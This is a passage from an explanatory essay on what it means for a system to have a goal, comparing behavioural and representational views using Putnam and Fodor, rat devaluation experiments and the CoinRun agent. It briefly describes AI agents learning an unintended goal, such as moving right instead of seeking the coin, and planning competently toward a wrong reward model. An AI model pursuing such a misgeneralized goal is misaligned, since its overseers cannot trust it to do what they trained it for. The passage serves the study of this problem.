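These cases bear on what it means for a system to have a goal. On one view, a goal is a pattern in behaviour, whatever mechanism produces it. Supporters of this view usually cite the philosophers Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor. Putnam argued in the 1960s that pain can't be one particular state of the brain, since a mammal and an octopus could both be in pain despite very different nervous systems. Fodor extended the argument to other sciences. For example, coins, notes and cheques can all be money without sharing any interesting physical property. Philosophers call this multiple realization. If it applies to goals, two animals could have the same goal even if their circuits were as different as those of two crabs.

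This view handles the three-state example well. An ideal agent behaves the same whether we credit it with the original reward or the new one, so there seems little point in asking which one it really has. This view also explains why we can say that a monkey prefers one juice to another without first finding a neuron that encodes value.

It works less well for the rats. A goal-directed lever press and a habitual one look alike until the food loses its value, so the pattern has to include what the animal would do in other circumstances. Packard and McGaugh's rats are a harder case. On Day 16, healthy rats repeated the turn in the probe, but they also knew the place, which only an injection into the brain revealed. Multiple realization is compatible with this, because Putnam identified mental states by their causal role, which includes their effects on other internal states. Two systems can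 therefore behave alike while their internal states play different roles.

A different view is that a goal must be an internal representation, and that researchers should look for it inside the system. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) discusses such goals, using the example of an agent that plans with two separate models, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that predicts reward. If the reward model is wrong, improving the other model can lead to worse results, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal. In such an agent, the reward model represents the goal and would be worth inspecting.

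But not every system has such a part. The actor with preferences of 0, 0, 1 and 0 reliably gets the most juice without representing how much juice any action brings. Even when a system does have a representation, it may not determine behaviour. The rats' memory of the place was intact on Day 16 but didn't determine their choice, and the CoinRun critic had learned a target that the actor did not pursue. A researcher would need to show that changing the representation changes the behaviour in the way a change of goal should. Even then, several internal explanations may pass the same tests, as they did for the small logic networks.

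The most defensible view is that a goal can be identified only over a stated range of situations. "The agent seeks the coin" then means that, in levels of a certain kind, the agent goes to the coin wherever it is. The original CoinRun training could not support that claim because the coin was always at the end of the level. Training with the coin in random places can, at least for levels like those the researchers tried. Adams and Dickinson's result supports a claim about rats with a certain amount of training, tested without food. It leaves open what the same rats would do after many more sessions.

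On this view, a claim about a goal covers only the tested range, so it offers no assurance about other situations, which are often the reason for asking about goals. Knowing the mechanism can help to extend the range. If a researcher finds a reward model inside an agent and shows that the agent plans with it, that gives some reason to expect the same goal in an untested maze. With only behaviour to go on, the researcher has to choose tests on which the rival goals predict different behaviour. For example, "coin", "wall" and "move right" would all have passed any test that left the coin against the right-hand wall.
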